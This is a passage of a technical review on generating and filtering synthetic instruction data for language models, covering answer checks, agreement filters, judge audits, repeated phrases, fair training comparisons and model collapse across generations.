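Coding tasks need tests as well, and usually the same model writes them. Sun and colleagues warn that such tests may cover too few cases or contain logical errors, so a faulty solution can pass. Allowing more attempts increases this risk. Abed and colleagues allow three per task, so a good task isn't discarded after one unlucky failure. But if a faulty solution had a 20% chance of passing its own tests, three faulty attempts would have a 49% chance of producing at least one pass. Running each solution against the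 tests from the other two attempts would catch some of these faulty solutions.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) reverses the order by having a model first make a working solution more demanding, then write the problem statement and tests around it. In the train example, the builder would start with a function that divides distance by time, add a waiting time, run it, and then ask for a matching question. This guarantees that a solution exists, but the statement can still omit a detail the program depends on, such as whether the 40 minutes include the stop.

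### Agreement between independent solutions

Loong's design also includes a second check, which compares an answer from running a program with one from reasoning in words and keeps the item if they match. Huang and colleagues expect the two methods to agree on a wrong answer only rarely, because they are so different. That expectation is reasonable for calculation slips but less convincing for questions that both methods misread in the same way.

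A cheaper version requires several answers from one model to agree, but these answers are much less independent. Suppose a solver wrongly averages the two speeds in the round-trip question 60% of the time, giving 75 km/h, and gets the correct 72 km/h the other 40%. Three answers will all agree 28% of the time, and 77% of those agreements will be on the wrong answer.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured the effect of majority voting on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy improved a great deal on a few problems. Both models were weak and usually got these problems wrong. Agreement between a model's answers is much better evidence that they are correct when the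 model can easily solve the problems.

Agreement among sampled answers can also expose a wrong reference answer. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral, describes sampling 16 answers per maths problem and discarding the problem if most of them agree with each other but not with the reference. In an expanded dataset, the generator's answer serves as the reference. Where the solver is reliable, a person could review these problems instead of deleting them, since many may need only a corrected answer.

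### Model judges and human samples

A model judge checks whether a question and its answer are acceptable. It is the only automatic check for work with no single right answer, such as essays or letters, and it can detect missing information that a program would ignore. But a judge that resembles the generator is likely to miss the mistakes the generator makes, so the builder needs to know how often it approves bad items.

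People can measure this on a sample. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes an audit of 50 approved cases for each of three types of generated question, which found no errors. To see how high the judge's error rate could still be, let *p* be the share of approved cases that are wrong. The chance of seeing no errors in 50 cases is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.82%

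At the usual 95% confidence, up to 5.82% of the approved cases could be wrong, or about 2,900 in a dataset of 50,000 examples. Pooling all 150 cases lowers this limit to 1.98%, provided that the three types are equally common. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 cases with no errors.

The auditor should also read a sample of what the judge rejected. An audit of approved items alone makes a very strict judge look excellent, even if it rejects many good ones.

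### What a strict filter throws away

*FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested a common filter that drops any maths problem a model labels unsolvable. On the human-written test problems of MATH, which were already known to be good, the filter dropped 30%, including half of those at the highest difficulty level. Any dataset builder can run the same test by mixing some human-written examples into the data and counting how many the filter keeps.

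The same team applied several filters to 150,000 generated problems. The solvability filter kept 70,000, requiring two of three solutions to agree kept 90,000, and requiring all three to agree kept 45,000. Keeping all 150,000 produced better models than any filter that removed problems. The counts don't show how many of the discarded problems were faulty.

Agreement filters remove a larger share of hard problems than easy ones, even when every problem is sound. Suppose a solver gets easy problems right 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time, and its wrong answers never match each other. Three answers will all agree on 72.9% of the easy problems but 12.5% of the hard ones. If 10% of the dataset was hard before filtering, under 2% will be hard afterwards. Requiring only two of the three answers to agree leaves about 5%.

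The solver's ability limits which problems survive filtering. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes a pipeline that first drops the problems a small model can solve, leaving 815,300. It then drops those that a stronger model fails to solve in five attempts, which removes another 44%. The problems removed in this second step must include both flawed ones and sound ones that were too hard for the stronger model, and the filter can't separate them. *Magistral* warns that a weaker model would probably have discarded many difficult problems as unsolvable, so its pipeline repeated the filtering with a stronger model.

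*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a final stage that discards about 97% of 29 million problems extracted from documents. The stage requires at least half of a problem's solutions to agree, but it also removes duplicates and filters by language, so disagreement accounts for only part of the loss. The agreement filter improved the trained model, and its exact threshold made little difference.

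Simple text rules can remove whole kinds of task. Evol-Instruct's rule against short responses containing "sorry" catches refusals, but it would also delete short apology notes. A filter for leaked prompt phrases could delete valid questions about how to write prompts.

Filtering doesn't always reduce variety. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a model checked questions about German law against the text of the statute and removed a quarter of them, leaving 23,905 of 31,777. According to the paper, most of the removed questions were noisy or redundant, and filtering did not suppress the rare questions that combine several sections of the law. A reviewer that can check questions against a source text may reduce variety less than one that has to guess whether a problem is solvable.

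Even so, filtering involves a trade-off between quality and diversity. In *SPARQ* (2025), filtering for quality improved performance on problems like those in the training data, while filtering for diversity improved it on unfamiliar ones. Recording the rejection rate for each category and difficulty level is a sensible safeguard. If the filter rejects 15% of the dataset but 70% of the find-the-mistake questions, someone should read the rejected questions, or a stronger solver should try them, before they are discarded.

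### Stock names and phrases

None of these checks would flag a well-written story for using a character name that many other stories share. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five versions of the request "Write a story". They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of just 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, Elias in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

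The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. It was also rare in the public training data of the Allen Institute's model. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in that model's post-training contained any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models towards the safest stories, away from adult content and copyrighted characters, but they have not tested this. If they are right, dataset builders can't expect a generator's word frequencies to match those in its training data.

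The prompts were deliberately bare, and adding a seed or persona would change the setting. But the same habits can still appear in the details, as when persona data included a Dr. Smith who was a linguist in one place and a chemist in another.

Different models also overuse the same words and phrases. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with a human baseline and listed the words that each overused most. "Flickered" was among the top 120 for 98.5% of the models. The counts of three-word phrases left out common words such as "a" and "above", and "voice barely whisper" was in the top 40 for 68.7% of the models.

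*AI Brown and AI Koditex* found "testament to" 222 times per million words in English text written by models and 7 times per million in comparable human text. The phrase was rare or absent in base models but common in instruction-tuned models from several companies. The paper attributes this to developers often tuning models on other models' output, which would pass the phrase along. This is plausible but unproven, and developers with similar tastes in good answers could produce the same pattern.

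To run this check on an expanded dataset, a builder counts how often each word and short phrase appears per million words, then divides that rate by the rate in human text. The ratio for "testament to" is about 32. The human text needs to be of the same kind as the dataset, because "km/h" would look like an artefact if the builder compared maths questions with novels. Setting a minimum count also helps, because a rare word can have a high ratio after only two or three uses.

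Repeated story openings should be counted separately from repeated names. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), the most common four-word opening begins 2.7% to 4.4% of stories in the median model and 22% in the worst. Repeated names are easy to fix because a program can replace them without changing the rest of the sentence. Replacing a phrase means rewriting the sentence, and the paper leaves open whether the prose would stay as good.

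### Skewed labels and social bias

To counter skewed labels, Self-Instruct has the generator choose the label before writing the input. Skew is hard to check for in the finished data, which has fewer than two instances per instruction on average, so a single instruction rarely shows it. The builder has to group similar instructions, such as every task about detecting errors in a sentence, and then count the labels in each group.

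Checking for social bias requires the same kind of grouping. Wang and colleagues name the amplification of stereotypes and slurs as a concern, and Seegmiller and colleagues raise the possibility of inherited bias in their maths data, but neither team measured it. A builder can start by having a program list the names, pronouns and occupations in each example and tabulate them together. For advice and judgement tasks, the builder can also change only the person's name or gender in a few hundred questions and have the generator answer them again. Answers vary a little between runs, so the generator should also answer the original questions a second time to provide a baseline.

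## Testing whether the expanded data improves a model

A dataset can pass every check for errors and variety and still make a model worse. TreeSynth (Wang et al.) reports that fine-tuning the open model Qwen-2.5 7B on the 7,500 human-written training problems of MATH lowered its score on the MATH test from 54.4% to 47.7%. A builder could not have predicted this drop by reading the problems, and so has to train a model on the data and test it.

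### What a fair test holds constant

A fair test compares training sets that differ in only one respect. For a maths dataset of 6,000 questions expanded from 175 seeds, five versions of one model would cover the most useful comparisons.

| Training data | Questions | What the comparison with the expanded set shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Whether training on the set helps at all |
| Seeds only | 175 | Whether expansion adds anything to the seeds |
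| One plain prompt, repeated | 6,000 | Whether the method beats simply asking for questions |
| Expanded set | 6,000 | |
| Expanded set, answers from a stronger model | 6,000 | Whether weak answers are holding the model back |

The same model should write the answers in every row except the last, including new answers for the seeds. Otherwise a gap between two rows could come from the answers rather than the questions. Depth rewriting makes examples longer, so rows with the same number of questions can contain different amounts of text, and the total word count is worth reporting too.

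The test questions should come from outside the project, since people who write their own test tend to include what they designed the data to teach. Training settings, such as the size of each update to the model, should be chosen using a separate set of validation questions. Wang and colleagues compared 96 combinations of settings, and with that many, the best result may be partly due to luck.

Chance also affects the final scores, partly through the choice of test questions. Suppose two models take the same test of *n* questions, *b* questions are solved only by the first model and *c* only by the second. The difference between their scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is roughly

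√(*b* + *c*) / *n*

With 1,000 questions, *b* = 60 and *c* = 40, the first model leads by 2 points with a standard error of 1 point, which is only just significant at the 95% level. Small tests are much less precise. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each one is worth 0.6 points.

This formula leaves out the variation between training runs caused by the order of the examples and other random choices. Three runs per dataset give a rough estimate of that variation. A difference between models trained on two datasets means little unless it is clearly larger than the differences between runs on the same dataset. Most of the results below come from single runs.

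### The first tests: Self-Instruct and WizardLM

In 2022, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on their Self-Instruct data and on two human-made collections of research tasks. To match dataset sizes, they used about 50,000 examples from each collection. On 119 held-out research tasks, the model trained on the generated data scored 39.9, compared with 37.9 for one human-made collection and 49.5 for the other, SuperNI. The test tasks also came from SuperNI, and the team attributes that collection's higher score to the similar style and formatting.

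The order changed on their other test, which had 252 instructions of the kind users might write, such as requests for emails or code. The model trained on generated data clearly beat both others, so each kind of data did best on the test that most resembled it. The people who wrote the instructions also rated the answers on a four-level scale. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.57 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

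The team used the same 252 instructions to test how the amount of training data affects ratings. They trained GPT-3 on subsets of the data, starting with the 175 seeds alone. Ratings kept improving as the data grew, but the last 36,000 instructions, after the first 16,000, added very little. On the research tasks, performance leveled off after only a few hundred instructions. Each plateau was measured with one model on one test, so 16,000 isn't a general target.

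Improving the answers helped more than adding instructions. The team had text-davinci-003, the model that later generated Alpaca's data, rewrite every output, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on the new version did 10% better. This is one of the cleanest comparisons in the literature because the instructions and inputs stayed the same. But a dataset whose answers are mostly right has less to gain, since the room for improvement here was unusually large: the team's own review had found only 58% of the original outputs acceptable.

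Depth expansion had its first large test in 2023. *WizardLM* describes fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on 70,000 examples sampled from the 250,000 that Evol-Instruct had produced. The sample was the same size as the training set for Vicuna 7B, which was trained on ShareGPT conversations. Ten annotators ranked answers to two sets of prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Test | Prompts | Result for WizardLM |
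|---|---|---|
| WizardLM's own test, against Vicuna | 218 | Win rate 12.4 points higher |
| Vicuna's test, against Vicuna | 80 | Win rate 3.8 points higher |
| WizardLM's own test, against ChatGPT | 218 | 28.0% wins, 40.8% losses |
| Hardest prompts of its own test, against ChatGPT | not given | 42.9% wins, 35.0% losses |

The team that built the data also assembled the 218 prompts. The prompts came from real projects and forums, but the team balanced them for difficulty, which suits a model trained on deliberately difficult instructions. On Vicuna's easier test, the lead shrinks to 3.8 points, or a net three prompts out of 80, which chance could easily produce.

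The win over ChatGPT on the hardest prompts is also doubtful, because GPT-4, as a second judge, preferred ChatGPT on them. *WizardLM* attributes the disagreement to human annotators' preference for tidy formatting and the extra credit they gave to code and maths that ran correctly. Correct code deserves extra credit, but formatting could have decided close comparisons. Running the code and checking the maths answers would have settled part of the disagreement.

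### More varied data is not always better data

TreeSynth offers more evidence on variety because its experiments cover three generators, two trained models and four tests. The table shows the results on GSM8K with training data from GPT-4o. Every training set had about 7,500 problems. A lower mean similarity means more variety.

| Training problems | Mean similarity | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
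|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.0 | 4.9 |
| Human-written | 0.40 | 68.8 | 58.2 |
| One prompt, repeated | 0.45 | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Evol-Instruct | 0.39 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Personas | 0.35 | 83.2 | 63.4 |
| TreeSynth | 0.35 | 86.1 | 66.7 |

Across the five training sets, Llama scored higher the more varied the set was. Qwen did not follow this pattern: it scored 7.5 points higher after training on the problems from the repeated prompt, which were the most repetitive, than after training on the Evol-Instruct problems. A builder would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same data depending on which model they tested.

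The gap looked even larger in the preprint, where Wang and colleagues gave 83.24 for the repeated prompt and 73.16 for Evol-Instruct. The published version gives 80.67 for the repeated prompt and 83.24 for persona data. Evol-Instruct's score on MATH rose from 45.3 to 61.1. The published trees are also larger, with up to 50 values per split instead of ten. The GSM8K tree now has 52,721 leaves, enough to supply 100,000 problems several times over. Because the versions differ this much and neither includes error bars, gaps of two or three points are weak evidence that one method is better.

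The preprint suggested that Evol-Instruct's dependence on seed data limited how far it could grow, so dataset size was a plausible cause. The published experiments include sets of 1,000 and 100,000 problems from every method, and they rule out dataset size as the main cause.

| GSM8K, data from GPT-4o | Qwen, 1,000 | Qwen, 100,000 | Llama, 1,000 | Llama, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, repeated | 80.7 | 82.5 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
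| Evol-Instruct | 73.8 | 79.4 | 56.9 | 66.6 |
| Personas | 81.9 | 83.1 | 62.5 | 67.8 |
| TreeSynth | 84.8 | 87.5 | 64.3 | 74.1 |

Qwen did better when trained on 1,000 problems from the repeated prompt than on 100,000 from Evol-Instruct. The source of the answers can't explain this difference, since all the generated sets used GPT-4o. But the source may explain the weak result for the human-written problems, which came with human-written solutions.

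Two other explanations seem more likely. The repeated prompt describes GSM8K problems, including that they take two to eight steps and use only the four basic operations, so the problems it produces resemble the test problems, even if they also resemble each other. Evol-Instruct starts from real GSM8K problems but moves further from them with each rewrite. Its rewrites are also more likely to contain contradictions or wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues did not check the answers.

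Qwen may also have had less to learn. It solved 55% of the problems without fine-tuning, and the first 1,000 repetitive examples improved it nearly as much as 100,000 did. This would be expected if it could already do most of the maths and mainly needed to learn how to set out a solution. Llama started lower and gained more from variety.

Problems from Evol-Instruct had a lower mean similarity than those from the repeated prompt for all three generators in all three styles of data (GSM8K, MATH and Python coding). Across two trained models and four tests, there were 24 comparisons of scores between the two methods. Models trained on the Evol-Instruct data scored higher in 13, lower in 8 and tied in 3. Llama scored higher with that data in 8 comparisons, lower in 3 and tied in 1, while Qwen scored higher in 5, lower in 5 and tied in 2. Mean similarity is therefore a weak guide to which dataset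 will train the better model.

TreeSynth came first or tied for first in all 24 comparisons, which is strong evidence for the method even with single runs. But variety, as measured by mean similarity, can't explain all of its advantage. In the coding data generated by Llama-3.3-70B, Evol-Instruct was slightly more varied than TreeSynth, with a mean similarity of 0.22 against 0.23. Yet on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, Llama-3.1 8B scored 40.6 after training on the Evol-Instruct data and 50.2 after training on the TreeSynth data. On HumanEval, Qwen scored 80.49 whether its GPT-4o training data came from the repeated prompt, Evol-Instruct or TreeSynth, although the mean similarities of those datasets ranged from 0.32 down to 0.19.

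Other measures may predict better. The gradient-based Vendi score predicted better in the experiment by Jung and colleagues, but they compared only two datasets, too few to establish a general rule.

### A classifier test without an outside test set

To test their method, Dynamic Context Evolution, Lingo and Chhajer trained a smaller model, the text classifier DeBERTa, to predict the category of each generated item, such as the topic of an exam question. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing. They scored the classifier with F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and combines the share of a category's items that it finds with the share of its guesses that are right. The table shows the results for exam questions.

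| Method | Training items | Test items | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 355 | 89 | 83.8% |
| Obviousness filter and duplicate rejection | 147 | 37 | 43.5% |
| Full method, duplicate threshold 0.85 | 54 | 14 | 12.7% |
| Full method, duplicate threshold 0.90 | 164 | 41 | 44.9% |

Increasing the filter's threshold from 0.85 to 0.90, so that it rejects fewer questions, raised F1 from 12.7% to 44.9%. Lingo and Chhajer conclude that the size of the training set had been the constraint. Scores do rise with the number of training items, and a strict filter can leave too few to learn from.

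However, the looser threshold can't account for all the extra data. At 0.85 the full method had rejected only 81 of its 1,000 candidate questions, so loosening the threshold could have added at most 81 items, but the labelled set grew by 137, from 68 to 205. The generator names the categories itself, and the classifier test uses only the largest ones, so much of the growth probably came from a new run in which the generator happened to reuse its labels more often.

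The labels affected other results too. For packaging ideas, the looser threshold lowered F1 from 30.5% to 14.2% as the number of categories rose from 9 to 22. With the same number of categories, the full method scored 19.3% and the plain prompt scored 17.1%, but the test had only 38 items, so the gap is smaller than the effect of one item.

Another problem is that each method was tested on items from its own dataset. The plain prompt's exam questions were highly repetitive, so its test items probably included near-copies of its training items, which would make 83.8% easy to reach. A builder could instead test all four methods on the same few hundred exam questions, written by teachers and with categories from a fixed list. The same test would also show which of several thresholds produces the best classifier.

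### Larger datasets, less controlled comparisons

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on InfinityInstruct-Subject and compared it with versions trained on other instruction datasets. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a 2023 version of GPT-4. A model judged equal to that version would score 50.

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
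|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 |
| GenQA, from the University of Maryland | 6,470,000 | 9.1 |
| ShareGPT conversations | 112,000 | 9.7 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1,000,000 | 12.9 |
| Magpie | 300,000 | 22.7 |
| Meta's own instruction-tuned version | over 10 million | 22.9 |
| InfinityInstruct-Subject | 1,460,000 | 36.2 |

Size alone doesn't determine the result. GenQA has more than four times as many examples as InfinityInstruct-Subject but scores only a quarter as high. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction sets need more depth. They may be right, but the datasets also differ in which model wrote the answers, and newer datasets tend to have answers from stronger models. A fairer comparison would draw 100,000 instructions from each dataset and have one model answer them all.

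The table also conflicts with *WizardLM*'s main result. The ShareGPT conversations beat Evol-Instruct in the table, but in the human evaluation the Evol-Instruct model beat Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT. The base model, samples and judges all differ, so neither result refutes the other, and either one alone is a weak basis for choosing between the two methods.

Sun and colleagues controlled more of these factors for CodeEvo, their coding method. The original Evol-Instruct coding data is not public, so they rebuilt it with the same seeds and models they used for their own data. Models trained on CodeEvo data did better on most of the benchmarks. Because CodeEvo differs from Evol-Instruct both in planning each new problem and in running and reviewing the solutions, the comparison can't show which step helped.

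A second comparison used only CodeEvo's hardest problems, those that survived at least three rounds of rewriting. Qwen3-8B improved more from 17,000 of these than from the 75,000 problems of OSS-Instruct. On LiveCodeBench, a difficult programming test, the OSS-Instruct version scored below the untrained model, while the CodeEvo version stayed about level with it. OSS-Instruct is a ready-made set from an earlier project, so the two sets differ in difficulty, answer quality and checking as well as size. The full set of about 100,000 items brought further gains, mostly on the harder tests, but these could come from a stronger generator, since a 120-billion-parameter model produced the full set and 32-billion-parameter models produced the 17,000.

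### Isolating the effect of variety

None of these experiments changes only the variety of the data. Abed and colleagues come closer by comparing equal numbers of similar and varied coding problems, 5,000 of each. But the similar set came from the data before duplicates were removed, so its quality may have differed too.

A builder can run a stricter version of the test on a pool of, say, 30,000 maths questions that have all passed the same answer check. The builder selects 5,000 questions that are close together in embedding space, 5,000 that are far apart, and 5,000 at random. All three sets should have the same mix of difficulty levels, similar lengths, and answers from the same model. After three training runs on each set, the outside test shows whether models trained on the more varied sets do better, and by how much.

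Choosing the sets by skill labels or solution code instead of embeddings tests whether those measures predict training results better. This matters for the maths dataset, where embeddings mostly reflect the story in each problem.

### Where to spend the budget

Generating the text usually costs less than training on it. Wang and colleagues estimate that 100,000 TreeSynth examples cost $3 to $9 to generate with an open model, and note that training on them costs far more. Small pilots are therefore worth running before the builder commits to one large dataset.

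If a human check finds many wrong answers, improving the answers is the best thing to try first. To test this, the builder has a stronger model answer a few thousand of the existing questions again, then trains one model on the old answers and another on the new ones. The test needs no new questions, and in Self-Instruct, answering questions again helped more than tripling the number of instructions did. If the two models perform equally well, the remaining errors are probably not the main problem.

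Generating more items is worthwhile while the model's score still rises with the size of the dataset. The builder can check this by training on a quarter, half and all of the data, and can stop when the last doubling adds less than the spread between runs. The TreeSynth results suggest that extra items help most when the data is varied and the model is weak. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 problems added 9.8 points for Llama with TreeSynth data, but 1.9 points with data from the repeated prompt. Wang and colleagues say that about 1,000 TreeSynth examples can match or beat 100,000 from other methods. That holds for Qwen on GSM8K, but not for Llama, which did better with 100,000 persona or Evol-Instruct problems than with 1,000 from TreeSynth.

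Breadth is the better choice when the model's failures cluster in categories with few examples. An average score can hide this, so the test needs a breakdown by category. On MATH, TreeSynth data beat persona data by 12.4 points in number theory but by only 3.5 in precalculus. Rebalancing a dataset can also help. When Wang and colleagues used the TreeSynth tree to rebalance their repetitive set of social reasoning questions, the trained model's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 86.8%. Rebalancing a persona-based set the same way raised accuracy from 85.7% to 88.6%. These gains may come partly from the quality of the new examples, as well as from the balance.

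Adding depth makes sense when the model does well on the easy test questions and badly on the hard ones, and when the builder can check the harder answers. The evidence for adding depth is best in coding, where solutions can be checked by running them. For a model that fails the round-trip question, a few hundred verified multi-stage problems are a sensible pilot. If the builder can't verify the answers, spending on new topics or a stronger answering model is safer.

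## Training on a model's own output over several generations

A generation is one full cycle of producing data and training a new model on it, and it may contain several rounds. Suppose the model trained on the expanded maths dataset does well in these tests, and the builder uses it to write the next dataset because it costs less to run than the old generator. Until now the generator has stayed the same from round to round, so a builder who found too few questions about rowing could change the prompt and ask again. A new generator trained on a dataset with too few rowing questions tends to write too few itself.

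### How rare content disappears

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that build up over generations: finite samples, models that can't fully represent the data, and imperfect training. Finite samples alone are enough to lose rare content. Suppose rowing questions make up 0.1% of what the first generator writes, and every new model reproduces the mix in its training data exactly. The chance that 1,000 generated questions include none about rowing is

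0.999^1000 = 0.37

A model trained on such a set never writes about rowing again. If the set does contain *k* rowing questions, the next set of 1,000 misses the subject with a chance of about e^(−*k*). Averaging over the likely values of *k* gives a rule for *L*ₙ, the chance that the subject has gone after *n* generations that each replace the data:

*L*ₙ₊₁ = exp(*L*ₙ − 1)

Starting from 0.37, the second generation gives exp(−0.63) = 0.53. The table continues the calculation and compares it with larger sets.

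| Generations | 1,000 questions each time | 10,000 each time | 1,000, then doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% | 42% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% | 45% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% | 45% |

If the set doubles each generation, the risk of losing a subject levels off, because a subject that survives the first few generations soon has too many copies to vanish by chance. However, the tenth set would need 512,000 questions. In a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves a similar result for simple statistical models, which collapse unless the data grows fast enough or the old data is kept.

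This loss doesn't show up in the average over many repetitions of the experiment. Rowing would still average 0.1% of the questions after two generations, because its share rises to about 0.21% in the 47% of cases where it survives. But someone building a dataset runs the process only once. Shumailov and colleagues show that a perfect learner eventually produces a single kind of example, and the chance that a given kind is the last one left equals its original share.

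Fine-tuned models don't fit this calculation exactly. They start from a pre-trained model that was trained on text about rowing, so a prompt can often bring the subject back. But they also tend to favour typical text, so rare subjects appear less often in their output than in their training data.

### The 2024 experiment

In a July 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text. The fine-tuned model continued every passage in the training set, and its continuations became the training set for the next model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts real text badly. Perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real text. It rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations trained only on generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of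 jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Keeping a random 10% of the original data in every generation left only minor degradation. The main result was probably worse than it had to be because the team used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favours common text. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the preprint of this work, perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Those models had not collapsed by a definition that requires error to grow without limit.

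### Replacing the data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data with each generation's output to adding that output to the original data and all earlier output. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. When they replaced the data, the error on held-out stories rose at every model size, and it rose faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0. When they accumulated the data, the error stayed level or fell.

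Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the team tried replacing the old data with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The error still rose, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data even when models wrote it.

They then proved a version of the result for linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. Let *d* be the number of inputs, σ² the noise and *T* the number of examples that each generation adds. The test error of generation *n* is

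replacing: σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

accumulating: σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

Generation *i* supplies 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the model 1/*i* as much as the first generation's did and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total squared error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first generation's, and its middle column is approximate.

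| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by an ever larger synthetic set | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

An error 1.6 times as large is bounded, but it is still worse than the result of training once on the real data and stopping. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same objection. The proof also assumes that the model is of the right type for the data and that no data is ever deleted. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that a wider class of models can avoid collapse, even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero, but it constructs cases outside the standard assumptions where models trained on accumulated data collapse arbitrarily fast. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it,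 and the generated faces lost rare details such as glasses.

### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a bleaker conclusion. They find that a synthetic share as small as 1% can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their proof also concerns linear regression. With *n* examples in total, of which a share *p*₂ is synthetic, the error for large *n* is roughly

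σ²*d*/*n* + *p*₂²*c*²

This leaves out a small term that also shrinks as *n* grows. The quantity *c*² measures the systematic difference between the synthetic and real answers. More data shrinks the first part of the error but not the second.

By the formula, if *c*² equals σ², a 1% synthetic share contributes as much error as the noise does once there are about 10,000 examples per input, and a 10% share does so at about 100. The 1% result therefore applies to very large datasets and does not mean that a few synthetic examples will spoil a small one. Dohmatob and colleagues also mixed generated stories into the training data of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Moderate amounts slowed the gains from more data. The team expects an eventual plateau but did not reach one.

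The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about the generator's mistakes. In the accumulation proof, each model's mistakes come from random noise, so they shrink when each generation has more data. In the strong-collapse proof, the synthetic data has the same error however much of it there is. A generator that makes occasional arithmetic slips is close to the accumulation case. One that always averages the two speeds in a round-trip question, giving 75 km/h instead of 72, is the strong-collapse case, because more of its answers won't correct the error.

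Dohmatob and colleagues also tested possible remedies. If the trainer gives synthetic examples less weight, the best weight for them falls towards zero as the data grows. Mixing in fresh real data at every generation restored the gains from scale, but the resulting models did worse than models trained on the real portion alone.

Later results from large-scale training are less discouraging. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one generation of training on rephrased web text, mixed with natural text, did not degrade performance at foreseeable scales. Training on textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch did raise the error on other kinds of text, especially when there was little data in total. Rephrasing probably keeps *c*² low because it preserves the content of a human source.

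### A loop for instruction data

The study closest to seed expansion is *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, from July 2026. It tested five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, starting each from human-written training questions. In every generation, the current model wrote new questions, and GPT-5 mini, a stronger outside model, checked the answers and rewrote them if necessary. The team added 500 of these examples to the existing training set, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same starting model on the whole set. After five generations, the training set for each model contained 2,500 synthetic examples as well as the human ones.

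Because the human data stayed in the training set, no model declined catastrophically, but individual skills suffered. Llama-3-8B improved at skills it already had, such as answering questions about money, and got worse at some it lacked, such as algebra and scheduling. The team calls this a "polarization of competence", which would be easy to miss in an average score.

The team estimated skills with DINA, a method from educational testing. A language model lists the skills that each question needs. DINA assumes that a model with all of those skills answers correctly 90% of the time, and that a model lacking any of them does so 10% of the time. It then infers the model's probable skills from its right and wrong answers. No expert checked the skill lists, and the 90% and 10% are assumptions, so the team describes the scores as a guide for generating data, not as measurements.

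The team's remedy, KITE, first prompts the current model to write questions on its weakest skills. To get less predictable questions, it multiplies the probability of each possible next word by the word's rank raised to the power 0.75. If "train", "bus" and "glacier" have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, they become 84%, 14% and 2% after rescaling to sum to 100%. The probabilities of the top few words change little, but the thousandth word becomes about 178 times as likely relative to the first. KITE generates 2,000 candidate questions this way.

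KITE then has the model answer each candidate question ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, using a measure that resembles a Vendi score and gives more weight to answers to which the model assigns higher probability. KITE drops the 20% of questions with the least disagreement, which are too easy or on which the model is confidently wrong, and the 20% with the most, which are probably too hard for it. It picks 500 from the rest. As with R-Zero, disagreement can also indicate a broken question, and the published prompt for GPT-5 mini requires a correct answer, with no option to reject the question.

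The table shows average accuracy over four tests of maths and science after five generations.

| Starting model | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct loop | KITE loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
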